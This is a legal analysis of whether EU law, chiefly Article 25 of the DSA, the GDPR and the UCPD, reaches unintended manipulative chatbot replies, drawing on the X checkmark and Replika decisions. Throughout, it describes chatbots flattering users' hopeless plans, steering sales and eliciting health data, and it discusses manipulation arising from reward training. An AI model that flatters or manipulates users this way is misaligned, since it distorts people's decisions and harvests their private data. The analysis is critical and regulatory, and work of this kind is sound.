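Intent is hard to prove because the evidence is usually inside the company. Few cases have a record like Amazon's. According to the FTC's complaint, which the agency's then chief technologist quoted in a speech, Amazon and its leaders knew of the problem and "slowed, avoided, and even undid" changes that would have reduced enrollment (Nguyen (2024), in *The Rebound Effect*). The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whom Dickinson cites, argues that when machines create deception and aim it at individuals, even requiring agencies to show how each consumer was deceived would put an "impossible burden of proof" on them.

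Sometimes a company adopts a confusing design without intending to confuse anyone. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to visitors at random and keeps the one that performs better. Suppose it swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons on an invitation to join a mailing list. The old page gets 300 sign-ups from 10,000 visitors, and the new page gets 360 from another 10,000. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time, so the company adopts the new page. But if 70 of the 360 meant to press "no", and nobody misread the old page, the new page attracted only 290 willing subscribers and won only because it confused people. The company cannot tell this from the totals. Dickinson therefore advises companies to find out why a design wins, for example by interviewing users.

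Repeated tests of this kind can gradually produce a misleading page without anyone intending to mislead. Nguyen, speaking for herself and not the FTC, said that A/B testing and learning algorithms let companies refine dark patterns faster. She urged investigators to examine the business incentives that led to an interface's design.

Training a chatbot on approval works much the same way. The score is a rater's preference or a thumbs-up instead of a click, and the procedure makes high-scoring behavior more common without establishing why it scores well. Like the swapped buttons, flattery can win because it raises the number the company measures. Unlike a web designer, who can review the winning page before launch, the developer cannot review every reply in advance. This makes it harder to blame the developer for any particular reply, but it is also a reason to judge the system by what it does.

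### From an effect test to unintended replies

It may seem to follow that an effect test covers unintended replies. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A design is a dark pattern if it substantially impairs people's ability to decide, whatever the company aimed at.
2. Some unintended replies substantially impair people's ability to decide.
3. A chatbot's tendency to give such replies is part of the design of its interface.

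If all three premises hold, the tendency is a dark pattern even though nobody at the provider intended it. The first premise follows from the effect tests in the table, at least in the fields they cover, but BVDW would deny it.

The second premise is factual, and whether it holds depends on what the reply is compared with. Going by Conlon and Schwardmann's results, a regulator who compares a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot may find no impairment, while one who compares it with a less flattering chatbot may find some. None of the definitions in the table specifies which comparison to use. In the FTC staff's phrase "choices they would not otherwise have made", "otherwise" could mean a neutral reply, a warning or no reply at all. The woman with the DVD rental shop, for instance, might have kept her savings after a warning but not after a neutral reply.

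The third premise is the most doubtful, since a design seems to need a designer. In disputes about websites, a company has chosen the screen and the parties argue about whether it meant to mislead. In our examples, the provider chose neither the words nor their effect. Gray and colleagues' definition excludes such a case because no designer uses knowledge of psychology against the user. The California statute is less strict. Its wording requires that someone "designed or manipulated" the interface, but not that anyone designed the effect.

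Treating an unintended effect as part of a product's design is normal in product liability law. American courts speak of a design defect when, for instance, a car tips over in sharp turns. No engineer wanted it to tip over, but it does so because of the height and width the engineers chose. A chatbot provider likewise chooses the training data, the reward signals and the system prompt, or at least whose model to use. If its chatbot praises hopeless business plans in 77 of 100 conversations, the flattery is as much a property of the product as the car's tendency to tip over.

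Manufacturers can calculate from the drawings whether a car will tip over, but they also discover defects by testing finished cars. Nobody can detect flattery by reading a model's billions of numbers, but researchers have measured it by testing finished chatbots. The comparison with cars fails for rare, accidental replies. If a chatbot praises such a plan once in 100,000 conversations because the sampling picked an improbable word, calling that reply part of the design stretches the term.

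The third premise is therefore sound for stable tendencies, but weak for isolated replies. It also leaves open whether a particular law counts a chatbot's words as part of its interface. In California, at least, a dark pattern can consist of words alone, because the state's regulations prohibit misleading statements and deceptive language in requests for consent.

### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

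Some philosophers would reject the argument because they think manipulation requires intent. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decisions, and their full account requires that the influence be intentional and that it target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide. Mooij and Puri (2025), in *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations*, call this account of online manipulation widely accepted and apply it to advertising in ChatGPT. A hot room can lead someone to sign a bad contract without noticing the heat's influence, but the room has not manipulated them. On this view, a chatbot whose flattery nobody aims at the user is closer to the hot room than to a con artist.

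Not every account of manipulation has this consequence. Mooij and Puri mention three other accounts, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as pressure or as trickery. Trickery seems to require someone who means to trick, but influence that bypasses reason does not obviously require anyone to intend it. Flattery can work by bypassing reason, and it can go unnoticed even when nobody conceals it. Only half of the participants in Shi and colleagues' study noticed the excessive praise.

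Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define manipulation in a way that includes aim but doesn't require a person to have that aim. They say a system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior raised its reward during training. The system is manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has thoughts or wishes. An investigator could compare what the training rewarded with how the chatbot behaves, for example by checking whether it adjusts its praise to whatever wins a particular user's approval.

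This answers the objection for some replies. Suppose a chatbot's training rewarded every subscription sold, and it learned to praise people's plans just before their free messages ran out. It would be acting as if it wanted to change their decision, even if no one at the provider had thought of flattery. Carroll and colleagues' definition fits the more usual case only loosely. Training on approval rewards a chatbot for replies that people like, and the woman already liked her plan. The praise may lead her to spend her savings, but the training didn't reward that outcome, so her decision is a side effect of the flattery.

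The term "manipulation" fits the biased reply even less well if the bias came from the training text. A model that has read more praise of its maker's assistant than of rival products may recommend that assistant even if no reward in its training depended on sales. The man who asked for the best assistant is just as poorly informed in that case. A law can protect him without calling the reply manipulation if it also prohibits other serious impairments of choice, as Article 25 of the DSA does for the interfaces it covers.

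## Whether Article 25 of the DSA covers a chatbot and its replies

Article 25 of the DSA can cover unintended effects if courts follow recital 67, but it applies only to "providers of online platforms", which excludes most chatbots. Paragraph 1 of the article, in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), forbids these providers to operate their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their decisions. For chatbots that are online platforms, it is debatable whether a reply nobody wrote is part of the interface, and whether the company is operating that interface in a prohibited way.

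### Which chatbots are online platforms

The DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry or store other people's information. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request, and counts as an online platform only if it also spreads that information to the public for them. Recital 14 excludes email and private messaging from this category, where the sender decides who receives the message.

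When the woman with the DVD rental shop types her rent and expected sales into a standalone chatbot, neither her prompt nor the reply reaches the public. The model also wrote the praise in the reply. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that chatbots don't fit the definition of a hosting service at all, because users don't provide the replies. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this for replies but not for prompts, which users expect to find again when they return to a conversation. In their view, ChatGPT hosts the prompts, but this doesn't make it an online platform because the prompts stay private.

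One part of ChatGPT meets the platform definition, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. Paying users can write instructions for their own version of the chatbot, called a custom GPT, and publish it where any registered user can find it. OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs are a minor feature of ChatGPT. The DSA exempts such features if, for technical reasons, they cannot work without the main service. Even if that defense failed, under recital 15 each rule applies only to the services within its scope. Article 25 might then protect someone who asks a stranger's "business coach" GPT a question, but not someone who asks ChatGPT the same question directly.

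Article 25 is more likely to cover chatbots built into social networks. X is an online platform, and its chatbot Grok can answer users in public posts. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). The Commission is also investigating X's integration of Grok, but the controversy concerns sexualized images of women and children (Tech Policy Press' *EU Decision Behind 120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*) rather than manipulative advice.

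It is harder to say whether Article 25 covers private conversations with a chatbot inside a platform's app. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, appears among the user's private chats, and people can talk privately to Meta AI inside Facebook and Instagram. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission's designation of Snapchat as a very large platform covers the social network but not the messaging service. Snapchat's owner could argue that My AI also falls outside the platform. But the exception for messaging concerns communication between people, and My AI's replies come from the company's own software. The answer would largely depend on how closely the chatbot is tied to the network. If it summarizes posts, suggests accounts to follow and answers from the network's search bar, it looks like a feature of the platform.

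### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest this description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

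The Commission uses "hybrid" to mean a service that both chats and searches. Lorente and Gardhouse had used it half a year earlier to mean a mixture of search engine and online platform, a classification that would have brought the platform part under Article 25.

Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that the designation leaves out most conversations. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine, however, see no sign that the decision separates ChatGPT's functions. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission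 applies it.

Under a narrow reading, the law could protect a user for only part of a conversation. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web, and does so for about 46% of queries, according to a figure Lorente and Gardhouse cite. Suppose the woman asks what shops in her town pay in rent, and then whether her plan is sound. The chatbot might search for the first answer and generate the second from its training. She would then lose the law's protection mid-conversation without noticing. Lorente and Gardhouse would avoid this by treating answers from training as search too, since both meet a need for information. That stretches the DSA's definition of a search engine, which requires that users can search, in principle, all websites.

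On either reading, the designation does not bring ChatGPT under Article 25. Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* shows that the article is in a section headed "Additional provisions applicable to providers of online platforms". The drafters named search engines where they wanted to bind them too, as in Article 24's duty to publish user numbers. Even if search engines are hosting services, a host counts as a platform only if it also spreads its users' information to the public. ChatGPT is therefore in the DSA's strictest tier but is not subject to its ban on dark patterns, which may bind a much smaller discussion forum.

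### What the risk duties add

Very large search engines do have duties that can apply to unintended replies. Under Article 34, they must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems, including algorithms. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on consumer protection, personal data, public health and mental well-being. A provider must look for such effects even if it did not intend them. Recital 81 mentions interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally" exploit the weaknesses of minors.

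Article 35 then requires the provider to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Its examples include testing and adapting algorithms and changing how a service works. The provider must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. An update like the one OpenAI released in April 2025 might count as such a function. A designated provider that knew of the risk of flattery and did not test for it would struggle to show that it had been diligent.

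These duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Even if the designation covers only search, Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", so the duties may still apply to it. They add that approved outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. That data could help show how often ChatGPT flatters people in actual use.

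Articles 34 and 35 do not ban manipulative replies. A provider can assess the risk of flattery, take reasonable measures and still run a chatbot that sometimes flatters. Their duties also apply only to designated services, so they would not cover a small company with a very sycophantic chatbot.

### Whether a reply belongs to the interface

Even if a chatbot belongs to an online platform, Article 25 covers only the platform's "online interfaces", which the DSA defines as "any software, including a website or a part thereof, and applications". A chat app and the program that runs the model are both software, but it is less clear that the definition includes the text they produce.

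Other articles of the DSA suggest that a chatbot's interface doesn't include its replies. Article 26 concerns advertisements that platforms present "on their online interfaces", and Article 35 uses the same phrase for AI-generated images, audio and video. This wording treats content as something that appears on an interface, not as part of it. The interface would then include only what surrounds the reply, such as the text box and the button for the paid tier.

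If all text on the screen counted as part of the interface, a social network would breach Article 25 whenever a user's post deceived someone. That would conflict with Article 6, which protects hosts that do not know of illegal content, and with Article 8, which rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. But a chatbot's reply comes from the platform's own software, and under recital 18, the protection for hosts does not cover information that the provider itself supplies. A court could therefore treat the replies as part of the interface without making platforms answerable for every user's post.

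Article 25 may cover a chatbot's replies even if the text is not itself the interface, because it prohibits running an interface "in a way that" deceives people, and text can be the means of deception. A false countdown is only a few digits, but nobody would excuse it as mere content. Recital 67 also speaks of distorting choices through an interface's "functionalities", and producing replies is a chatbot's main function. This reading seems the better one, and it is most persuasive where a reply does the job of a menu or button, for example when a user asks the chatbot to cancel a subscription and it talks them out of it. The praise for the DVD rental shop is further from what the drafters had in mind, but it comes from the same function.

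### Operating a model that nobody scripted

Article 25 uses the verbs "design", "organise" and "operate". A provider can fairly say that it did not design the sentence that praised the woman's plan, but it is harder to deny that the provider operates the software that produced the sentence. A casino operates a slot machine although nobody there chooses where the reels stop. The casino chose the machine, can look up or measure how often it pays out, and can switch it off. A chatbot provider likewise chooses the model, can measure how often it flatters people, and can withdraw a version, as OpenAI did.

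The provider could object that the examples in recital 67 all involve decisions about a screen, such as making one option more prominent or cancellation cumbersome. "Operate" might then mean only keeping such a screen online. But the recital's list is explicitly not exhaustive, and its words "on purpose or in effect" would add little if every dark pattern had to begin with a manipulative choice.

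The phrase "in a way that" limits Article 25 because it describes how a company runs its interface, which suggests a recurring pattern. A chatbot that praises most of the hopeless business plans it is shown fits, but a rare flattering reply does not. Article 25 does not require the provider to know about the tendency, although a provider that has seen it in test results and leaves the model online has the weakest defense.

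### Deceiving, manipulating and distorting

A company can breach Article 25 by deceiving users, manipulating them or otherwise materially distorting or impairing their decisions. "Deceives" fits the biased reply best, because the man who asked for the best AI assistant wrongly believes he has received a neutral comparison. It fits flattery less well, since "bold and well thought out" is an opinion, though users may be deceived if they take it for an honest assessment. Calling either reply manipulative is open to the philosophers' objection that manipulation needs a manipulator.

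The last possibility avoids that objection because "distorts" and "impairs" describe a result. "Otherwise" also implies that deception and manipulation are kinds of distortion, which supports reading the whole prohibition as a test of effects. "Materially" excludes trivial influence, but the DSA gives no figure or method for measuring it. A regulator would still have to choose what to compare a flattering reply with, and that choice could decide the case.

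Article 25 protects "free and informed decisions" and does not limit them to purchases. It could cover a person who stops taking medication because a chatbot congratulates them on doing so, or one who invests in a hopeless shop.

### How the Commission has enforced the ban

The first decision to find a breach of the DSA was partly about a dark pattern. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €45 million for its blue checkmarks (EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*). For more than 13 years, a checkmark had meant that Twitter had verified who was behind an account. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could pay for one, but its appearance changed little if at all (Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's 120 Million X Decision*). The Commission found that this breached Article 25(1).

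According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the reasoning is that users can buy verified status without a meaningful identity check, so X's verification badge gives a deceptive appearance of authenticity. This argument doesn't require a finding that X wanted to deceive people. But fault matters for the fine. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) relies partly on Article 74(1), which allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches.

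The case gives some support for reading Article 25 to cover content, because the badge deceived people through its meaning rather than through a confusing layout, and a chatbot's words can do the same. It is a weaker precedent for unintended replies, because X had chosen to sell the badge and knew, without needing to run tests, what buyers had to do to get it.

Later cases have dealt with design more broadly. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) lists the actions of July 2026. The Commission preliminarily found that the addictive designs of Instagram and Facebook breached the DSA, and that TikTok had failed to ensure safe accounts for minors. It also fined AliExpress €550 million, about twelve times the fine for X's checkmark, for failing to assess and mitigate the risks of illegal products. Chapman links none of these actions to Article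 25. The AliExpress case shows that breaching the duties to assess and mitigate risk can lead to a large fine, even though those duties ban no particular design.

### Extending the ban to chatbots

The EU could amend Article 25 to include search engines. That would cover ChatGPT, at least when it searches the web, but not a companion chatbot that never does. Covering all chatbots would require a larger change, because Article 2 limits the DSA to intermediary services, and a chatbot that writes its own replies may not be one. Lorente and Gardhouse's hybrid classification needs no amendment, but so far it would bring only published custom GPTs under the platform rules.

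One argument against classifying ChatGPT as a platform is that platforms are generally exempt from liability for content their users upload. Stan argues that the label would have implied that ChatGPT's replies are someone else's material. This is a good reason not to describe replies as hosted content, but a weaker argument against a targeted amendment. Lawmakers could extend the ban to chatbots without extending the exemption, and recital 18 already withholds the exemption from information that comes from the provider itself.

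The legal scholar Joan Barata doubts that the DSA suits chatbots at all. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean*, he objects that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in a strict sense, and that developers build some of a chatbot's content policies into the technology instead of writing them as rules. A duty to publish moderation rules, for example, is easier to apply to a social network that deletes posts than to a model trained to avoid certain answers. The objection about policies carries less weight for Article 25, which prohibits a result however a company writes its policies.

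Olaizola Rosenblat supports the designation but wants the Commission to clarify how the existing duties apply to services the drafters did not foresee. Article 25(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on specific practices, such as repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice. The Commission could use guidelines to explain when a chatbot's persistence becomes a dark pattern, but not to extend the article to companies it does not bind.

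### The flattering reply on two services

If the woman gets her advice from a standalone chatbot, Article 25 does not apply, because the provider runs no online platform. Even a provider that deliberately trained its chatbot to praise hopeless plans would not breach the article. However, if the service is a designated search engine, the provider must assess and reduce the risk of flattery, provided that those duties extend to the chat function.

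Now suppose she asks a chatbot inside a social network's app that also summarizes posts and answers questions in the search bar. Article 25 binds the network's provider, and the chatbot is probably part of its interface. If tests show that the chatbot praises most hopeless plans, the provider operates that interface in a way that may materially distort users' decisions, whether or not anyone intended the praise. A regulator would have a reasonable but untested case, and would need evidence that the praise changes users' decisions. The case could also fail under Article 25(2), which excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers. The woman bought the paid tier after the chatbot praised her plan, so the provider could argue that the UCPD applies instead.

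## The exclusion in Article 25(2) and intrusive replies under the GDPR

Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR from the DSA's ban on dark patterns, which could end a case against a social network's chatbot before a regulator examines its replies. The DSA does not define "covered by", and the meaning matters a great deal because the two laws govern most of what companies do to consumers and with personal data.

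The European Commission's proposal of December 2020 contained no ban on dark patterns. In January 2022 the European Parliament proposed one for all intermediary services, "without prejudice" to the GDPR, which would have let both laws apply to the same screen. In the final negotiations, the lawmakers limited the ban to online platforms and excluded outright any practice covered by the GDPR or the UCPD. Recital 67 gives no real reason for the exclusion and only repeats that the ban concerns practices "not already covered" by the two older laws. This wording suggests that the lawmakers wanted to avoid duplication.

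EU law usually handles overlaps differently. Under the UCPD, for instance, more specific EU rules prevail only where they conflict with it, and otherwise both apply. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems has no exclusion like the DSA's.

### Two readings of "covered"

Under what may be called the scope reading, the UCPD or the GDPR covers every practice it regulates, including lawful ones. Under the breach reading, it covers only the practices it prohibits.

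Suppose a man tells a chatbot in a social network's app about a quarrel with his sister. The chatbot assures him that he is entirely right, and he breaks off contact with her. A court might treat the chatbot's replies as a commercial practice, since they are part of a service that the company supplies to consumers. But it might find no breach of the UCPD, because his decision did not concern a product. On the scope reading, Article 25 would not apply, so neither law would prohibit the reply. On the breach reading, Article 25 would apply, and a regulator could ask whether the flattery materially distorted his decision.

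| What the social network's chatbot does | Article 25 on the scope reading | Article 25 on the breach reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters a consumer in a way the UCPD prohibits | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Flatters a consumer in a way the UCPD regulates but permits | Does not apply | Can apply |
| Draws out personal data in breach of the GDPR | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Flatters someone who is using it for their company's business | Can apply | Can apply |

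Under the scope reading, Article 25 does little beyond protecting business users. A shopkeeper who asks the chatbot about her stock would have a protection that her customers lack, even though consumer protection is one of the DSA's stated aims. The breach reading avoids this result and has some support in the wording of the UCPD, which applies to "unfair" commercial practices rather than to all of them.

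But the breach reading strains the ordinary meaning of "covered", since parking rules cover a car even when it is legally parked. The reading would also let a platform defend itself against Article 25 by proving that it had broken the UCPD. And before applying the DSA, a regulator would have to decide that the practice was lawful under a different statute, which it may have no power to enforce.

Scholars have defended both readings. The breach reading seems better because it gives consumers some benefit from a ban meant to protect them. The benefit is small, because the UCPD's general clause is so broad that few practices could distort a consumer's choice and still be lawful under it. The quarrel between brother and sister may be one such practice, because the UCPD protects only transactional decisions. In a master's thesis at Maastricht University, *Dark Patterns and Privacy Rights in the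 Digital Age*, Herbiet (2025) likewise concludes that the overlap with the GDPR limits how effective the DSA's ban can be.

The Commission has not settled the matter. When it fined X over the blue checkmark, it applied Article 25 to a badge sold to consumers without discussing whether the UCPD already covered the sale. Its decision is hard to reconcile with the scope reading, although its silence on the UCPD is weak evidence of how it interprets the exclusion. Repealing Article 25(2) would end the uncertainty and let both laws apply, as they do elsewhere in EU law.

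### The data protection authorities' test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addresses the GDPR half of the exclusion in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The guidelines were open for public comment until 31 October 2025, and the Board has since published a second version. In the consultation version, the GDPR's coverage of a dark pattern depends on whether a company is processing personal data and whether the behavior that the pattern influences relates to that processing.

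The Board gives the example of a shop warning customers that only a few products are left. The GDPR may not cover the warning if it only pushes people to buy, but it does if the shop adds that customers should enter their email address to reserve one, because the pressure then yields personal data. The same applies to any pattern that leads people to give more data than they otherwise would.

This test depends on what a practice is about, not on whether it breaks the GDPR, so it is closer to the scope reading. The two readings rarely lead to different results here, though, because the Board considers dark patterns covered by the GDPR "generally unlawful".

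Santos, Bielova and colleagues object in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay* that a misleading default setting can influence people before a company has collected any data, so a test that requires processing may miss it. They also object that the Board does not explain how closely the behavior must relate to the processing. In the email example, they would apply the GDPR only to the request for an address and still apply the DSA to the false claim about stock, because that claim remains deceptive.

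Splitting a practice this way is manageable for a web page with two sentences. But in a long conversation, a chatbot may flatter the user, recommend a product and ask about their health within a few lines, so different laws, enforced by different authorities, could govern consecutive replies.

The GDPR covers the intrusive questions in the chat about the rain and a dull weekend, because the user's answers give the provider health data that it would not otherwise have had. Under the Board's test, Article 25 of the DSA therefore does not apply to them, even if the chatbot belongs to a social network. The user loses little protection, since the GDPR also binds providers of standalone chatbots, which the DSA's ban does not cover.

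### What the GDPR requires of the provider

The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. For a consumer chatbot, this is normally the provider. None of the relevant duties requires proof that the controller wanted to obtain too much data, although fault can matter when an authority decides on a fine.

Article 5 requires controllers to process personal data fairly, which according to the Board means not processing it in a way that is "detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the data subject". Someone who mentions the weather to a chatbot does not expect its next question to lead to the company storing their medical history, whether an employee scripted that question or the model produced it. Under the Board's advice on fairness, as quoted by the law firm Keller and Heckman, controllers should also avoid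 manipulative "language or design" when they present information and options about data. That wording is helpful for chatbots because it does not limit manipulation to layout.

Data minimization, another principle in Article 5, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. Applying it means comparing the data collected with the purpose, regardless of the company's motives. This is difficult because the controller chooses the purpose. Information about a user's medicines is unnecessary for small talk, but a provider could try to avoid the limit by declaring that its purpose is "personal conversation", for which almost any fact might be useful. However, Article 5 also requires purposes to be specified and explicit, and a purpose that would justify any question is hardly specific.

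Under Articles 4 and 7, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove it. Companies can process ordinary data without consent in some cases, such as to perform a contract. But Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless a special exception applies, and for a chatbot the obvious one is explicit consent. Whether someone has consented depends on what they knew and agreed to, so a provider that meant to explain its memory feature but failed to does not have informed consent.

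Article 25 of the GDPR, a separate provision from the ban in Article 25 of the DSA, requires data protection by design and by default. Controllers must build safeguards such as data minimization into their systems, both when they plan the processing and during it. By default, they may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. Intent is irrelevant here too, but the duty to build in safeguards resembles a negligence rule because it depends on the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. A provider that never checked what its chatbot asks has probably breached that duty, while one that tested thoroughly and missed a rare fault may not have.

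Testing can reduce the risk but not exclude it. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 test conversations about weather and weekends, and the chatbot asks about health in none of them. The provider can then be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. If users have a million such conversations a day, that could still mean nearly 3,000 intrusive questions daily. Whether 1,000 tests are enough therefore depends on the size of the service and how sensitive the answers are.

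### Deceptive design patterns in a conversation

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2022) list six categories of dark patterns, written for social networks' sign-up pages, settings and privacy notices. The table describes each category and adds an invented counterpart for chatbots.

| Category | On a screen | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
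| Overloading | So many requests or options that people share more than they meant to | The chatbot returns to the user's health after they have changed the subject |
| Skipping | A design that makes people forget about data protection | The talk is so friendly that the user forgets a company is storing it |
| Stirring | Emotional appeals or visual nudges | The chatbot sounds worried and asks which medicines the user takes |
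| Obstructing | Hurdles for people who want information or control over their data | The user wants to delete an answer, and the chatbot sends them to a setting that does not exist |
| Fickle | Inconsistent design that makes privacy controls hard to find | The chatbot explains its memory feature differently each time |
| Left in the dark | Hidden or ambiguous information about data use | The chatbot is vague about who can read the conversation |

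All six of the Board's categories have a plausible counterpart in chatbot replies, unlike many of Brignull's interface patterns. The Board's categories apply more easily to chatbots because most of them describe an effect on the user rather than an arrangement of buttons. The nonexistent setting is also a typical example of an unintended reply, since models sometimes make up menu items.

The dark pattern categories don't fit intrusive chatbot replies perfectly. On a sign-up page, the company openly asks for data and the pattern distorts the user's answer, but in a chat the question itself may be the problem, even if neutrally worded. A single polite, unprompted question about medicines matches none of the categories well, and data minimization addresses it better.

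The Board's definition of a deceptive pattern also seems to require intent, because it refers to interfaces that "aim to influence users" into unintended, unwilling or harmful decisions about their data. Herbiet adopts this definition but notes that dark patterns can also arise from oversight or poor design. She argues that any design that leaves users worse off should count as malicious, even if nobody intended it, although the word normally implies intent. Her conclusion is compatible with the GDPR, because the Board's guidelines only explain the regulation and cannot add a requirement of intent to it. An intrusive reply that falls outside the definition can still be unfair or excessive under Article 5.

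Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on the use of dark patterns* reports that the Board encourages platforms to run A/B tests and user interviews and to keep screenshots, to show that users receive the information they are entitled to. This advice suits chatbots well, since a provider could keep transcripts of test conversations and count the unnecessary questions. Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the principles, so a provider that does not know what its chatbot asks already has a compliance problem.

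### The Replika fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied these duties to Replika, a chatbot that invites intimate conversation. Users can create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It later conditionally suspended the order, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million (Garante, *AI*, 2025).

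The full decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), rests on three failings as of 2 February 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including the development of its model. Its privacy policy was available only in English, left out essential information such as how long Luka kept data, and was misleading in places. Luka did not check users' ages, although it said the service was for adults only. An appeal was pending when the Garante published the decision.

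The Garante objected that Replika gave minors unsuitable replies, some of them sexually explicit, but it treated those replies as a risk that Luka should have assessed and reduced in advance. It did not examine who or what had produced them, and it did not base the fine on any question the chatbot had asked. It left the validity of Luka's legal bases to a separate investigation. So the decision is no precedent for the claim that an intrusive reply breaches the GDPR.

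Its reasoning on minors comes closer. Luka offered Replika only to adults, and the Garante concluded that any data from minors exceeded what this purpose required. The lack of age checks therefore breached both data minimization and data protection by design. Luka's terms excluded minors, but this did not help the company because it had taken no measures to keep their data out.

The same reasoning can apply to an intrusive reply. A provider that offers a chatbot for everyday conversation has no need for medical histories, and it cannot excuse itself by saying that it never wanted them if it did nothing to stop the chatbot from asking. But a court might expect less of this provider, because an age check is a familiar measure at a single point in the service, whereas an intrusive question can come up anywhere in a conversation and is harder to prevent.

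Luka also told the Garante that it improved its model using users' reactions to replies, such as "like" or "love", together with small pieces of the conversation, after removing names and other identifiers. If users react warmly when a chatbot takes an interest in them, training on these reactions could make personal questions more common even if nobody intended it. The decision contains no evidence that this happened.

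### When the user volunteers the answer

Luka argued that it did not collect sensitive data, because users shared such details spontaneously, and that this sharing amounted to explicit consent. The Garante recorded this argument, which is the hardest objection to answer, but did not rule on it.

This view has some merit, because nobody forces an adult to tell a chatbot about their illnesses. The user can ignore the question, change the subject or close the app. Some people, including one of Shi and colleagues' participants, enjoy it when a chatbot seems interested in them. It would be patronizing for the law to treat every answer to a personal question as involuntary. A chatbot that never asked such questions would also be of little use to someone who wants advice about their sleep.

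But a user who chooses to tell the chatbot about their medicines during this conversation has not thereby agreed that the provider may keep the information for years or train a model on it. Explicit consent needs an express statement about a specific use, which an answer in a chat about the weekend does not contain. The answer is also not "spontaneous" when the chatbot raised the subject.

Valid consent would not settle the matter either, because data minimization also applies to data that people hand over willingly. A sports club may not collect its members' tax returns just because they are happy to send them. The same principle limits how forms can be designed. Santos and colleagues criticize Facebook's form for reporting illegal content. Users in Austria, France and Germany choose from a menu of between 11 and 23 legal provisions, while users elsewhere get an empty text field, which can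 lead them to disclose more personal data than the report needs. They don't have to enter private details, but the platform chose to leave the field open. A chatbot also gives users an open text field, and its replies can include questions.

Data protection by design therefore moves the inquiry from the user's choice to the provider's. The provider cannot script each question the chatbot asks, but it can instruct the chatbot not to ask about health unless the task requires it, and it can keep sensitive answers out of the memory feature and the training data. It can also filter replies. Luka told the Garante that its filters already recognized language associated with self-harm or insults and could make the model change the subject. A provider with such filters will find it hard to claim that it is technically impossible to steer conversations away from unnecessary medical questions.

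Relying on users to protect themselves would also work badly in practice. Santos and colleagues cite research in which people who were aware of manipulative designs were not necessarily better at resisting them. Resisting is even harder in a conversation, because it feels rude to leave a friendly question unanswered, even one from a machine.

The argument from free choice is stronger when the chatbot did not ask for the information. If a user mentions their diabetes while looking for a recipe, the provider may need that information to answer, and the chatbot did nothing to elicit it. The provider still needs an exception under Article 9 to process the health data, but this is a general problem with open text fields, not a form of manipulation.

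Companion chatbots are harder to judge. If a provider openly offers emotional support, a question about medicines may serve the user's purpose in coming, and data minimization then rules out much less. Replika's users, for example, could choose a therapist as their companion, and a good therapist would ask about medication. Users of such a service are protected mainly by explicit consent and strict limits on what the provider does with their answers.

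## Unfair commercial practices and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Unlike the DSA's ban on dark patterns, the UCPD applies to a standalone chatbot as much as to one inside a social network. It does not generally require intent, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has applied it to honest mistakes. But the directive protects people's decisions about products, whereas a manipulative chatbot reply may concern a business plan or a family quarrel.

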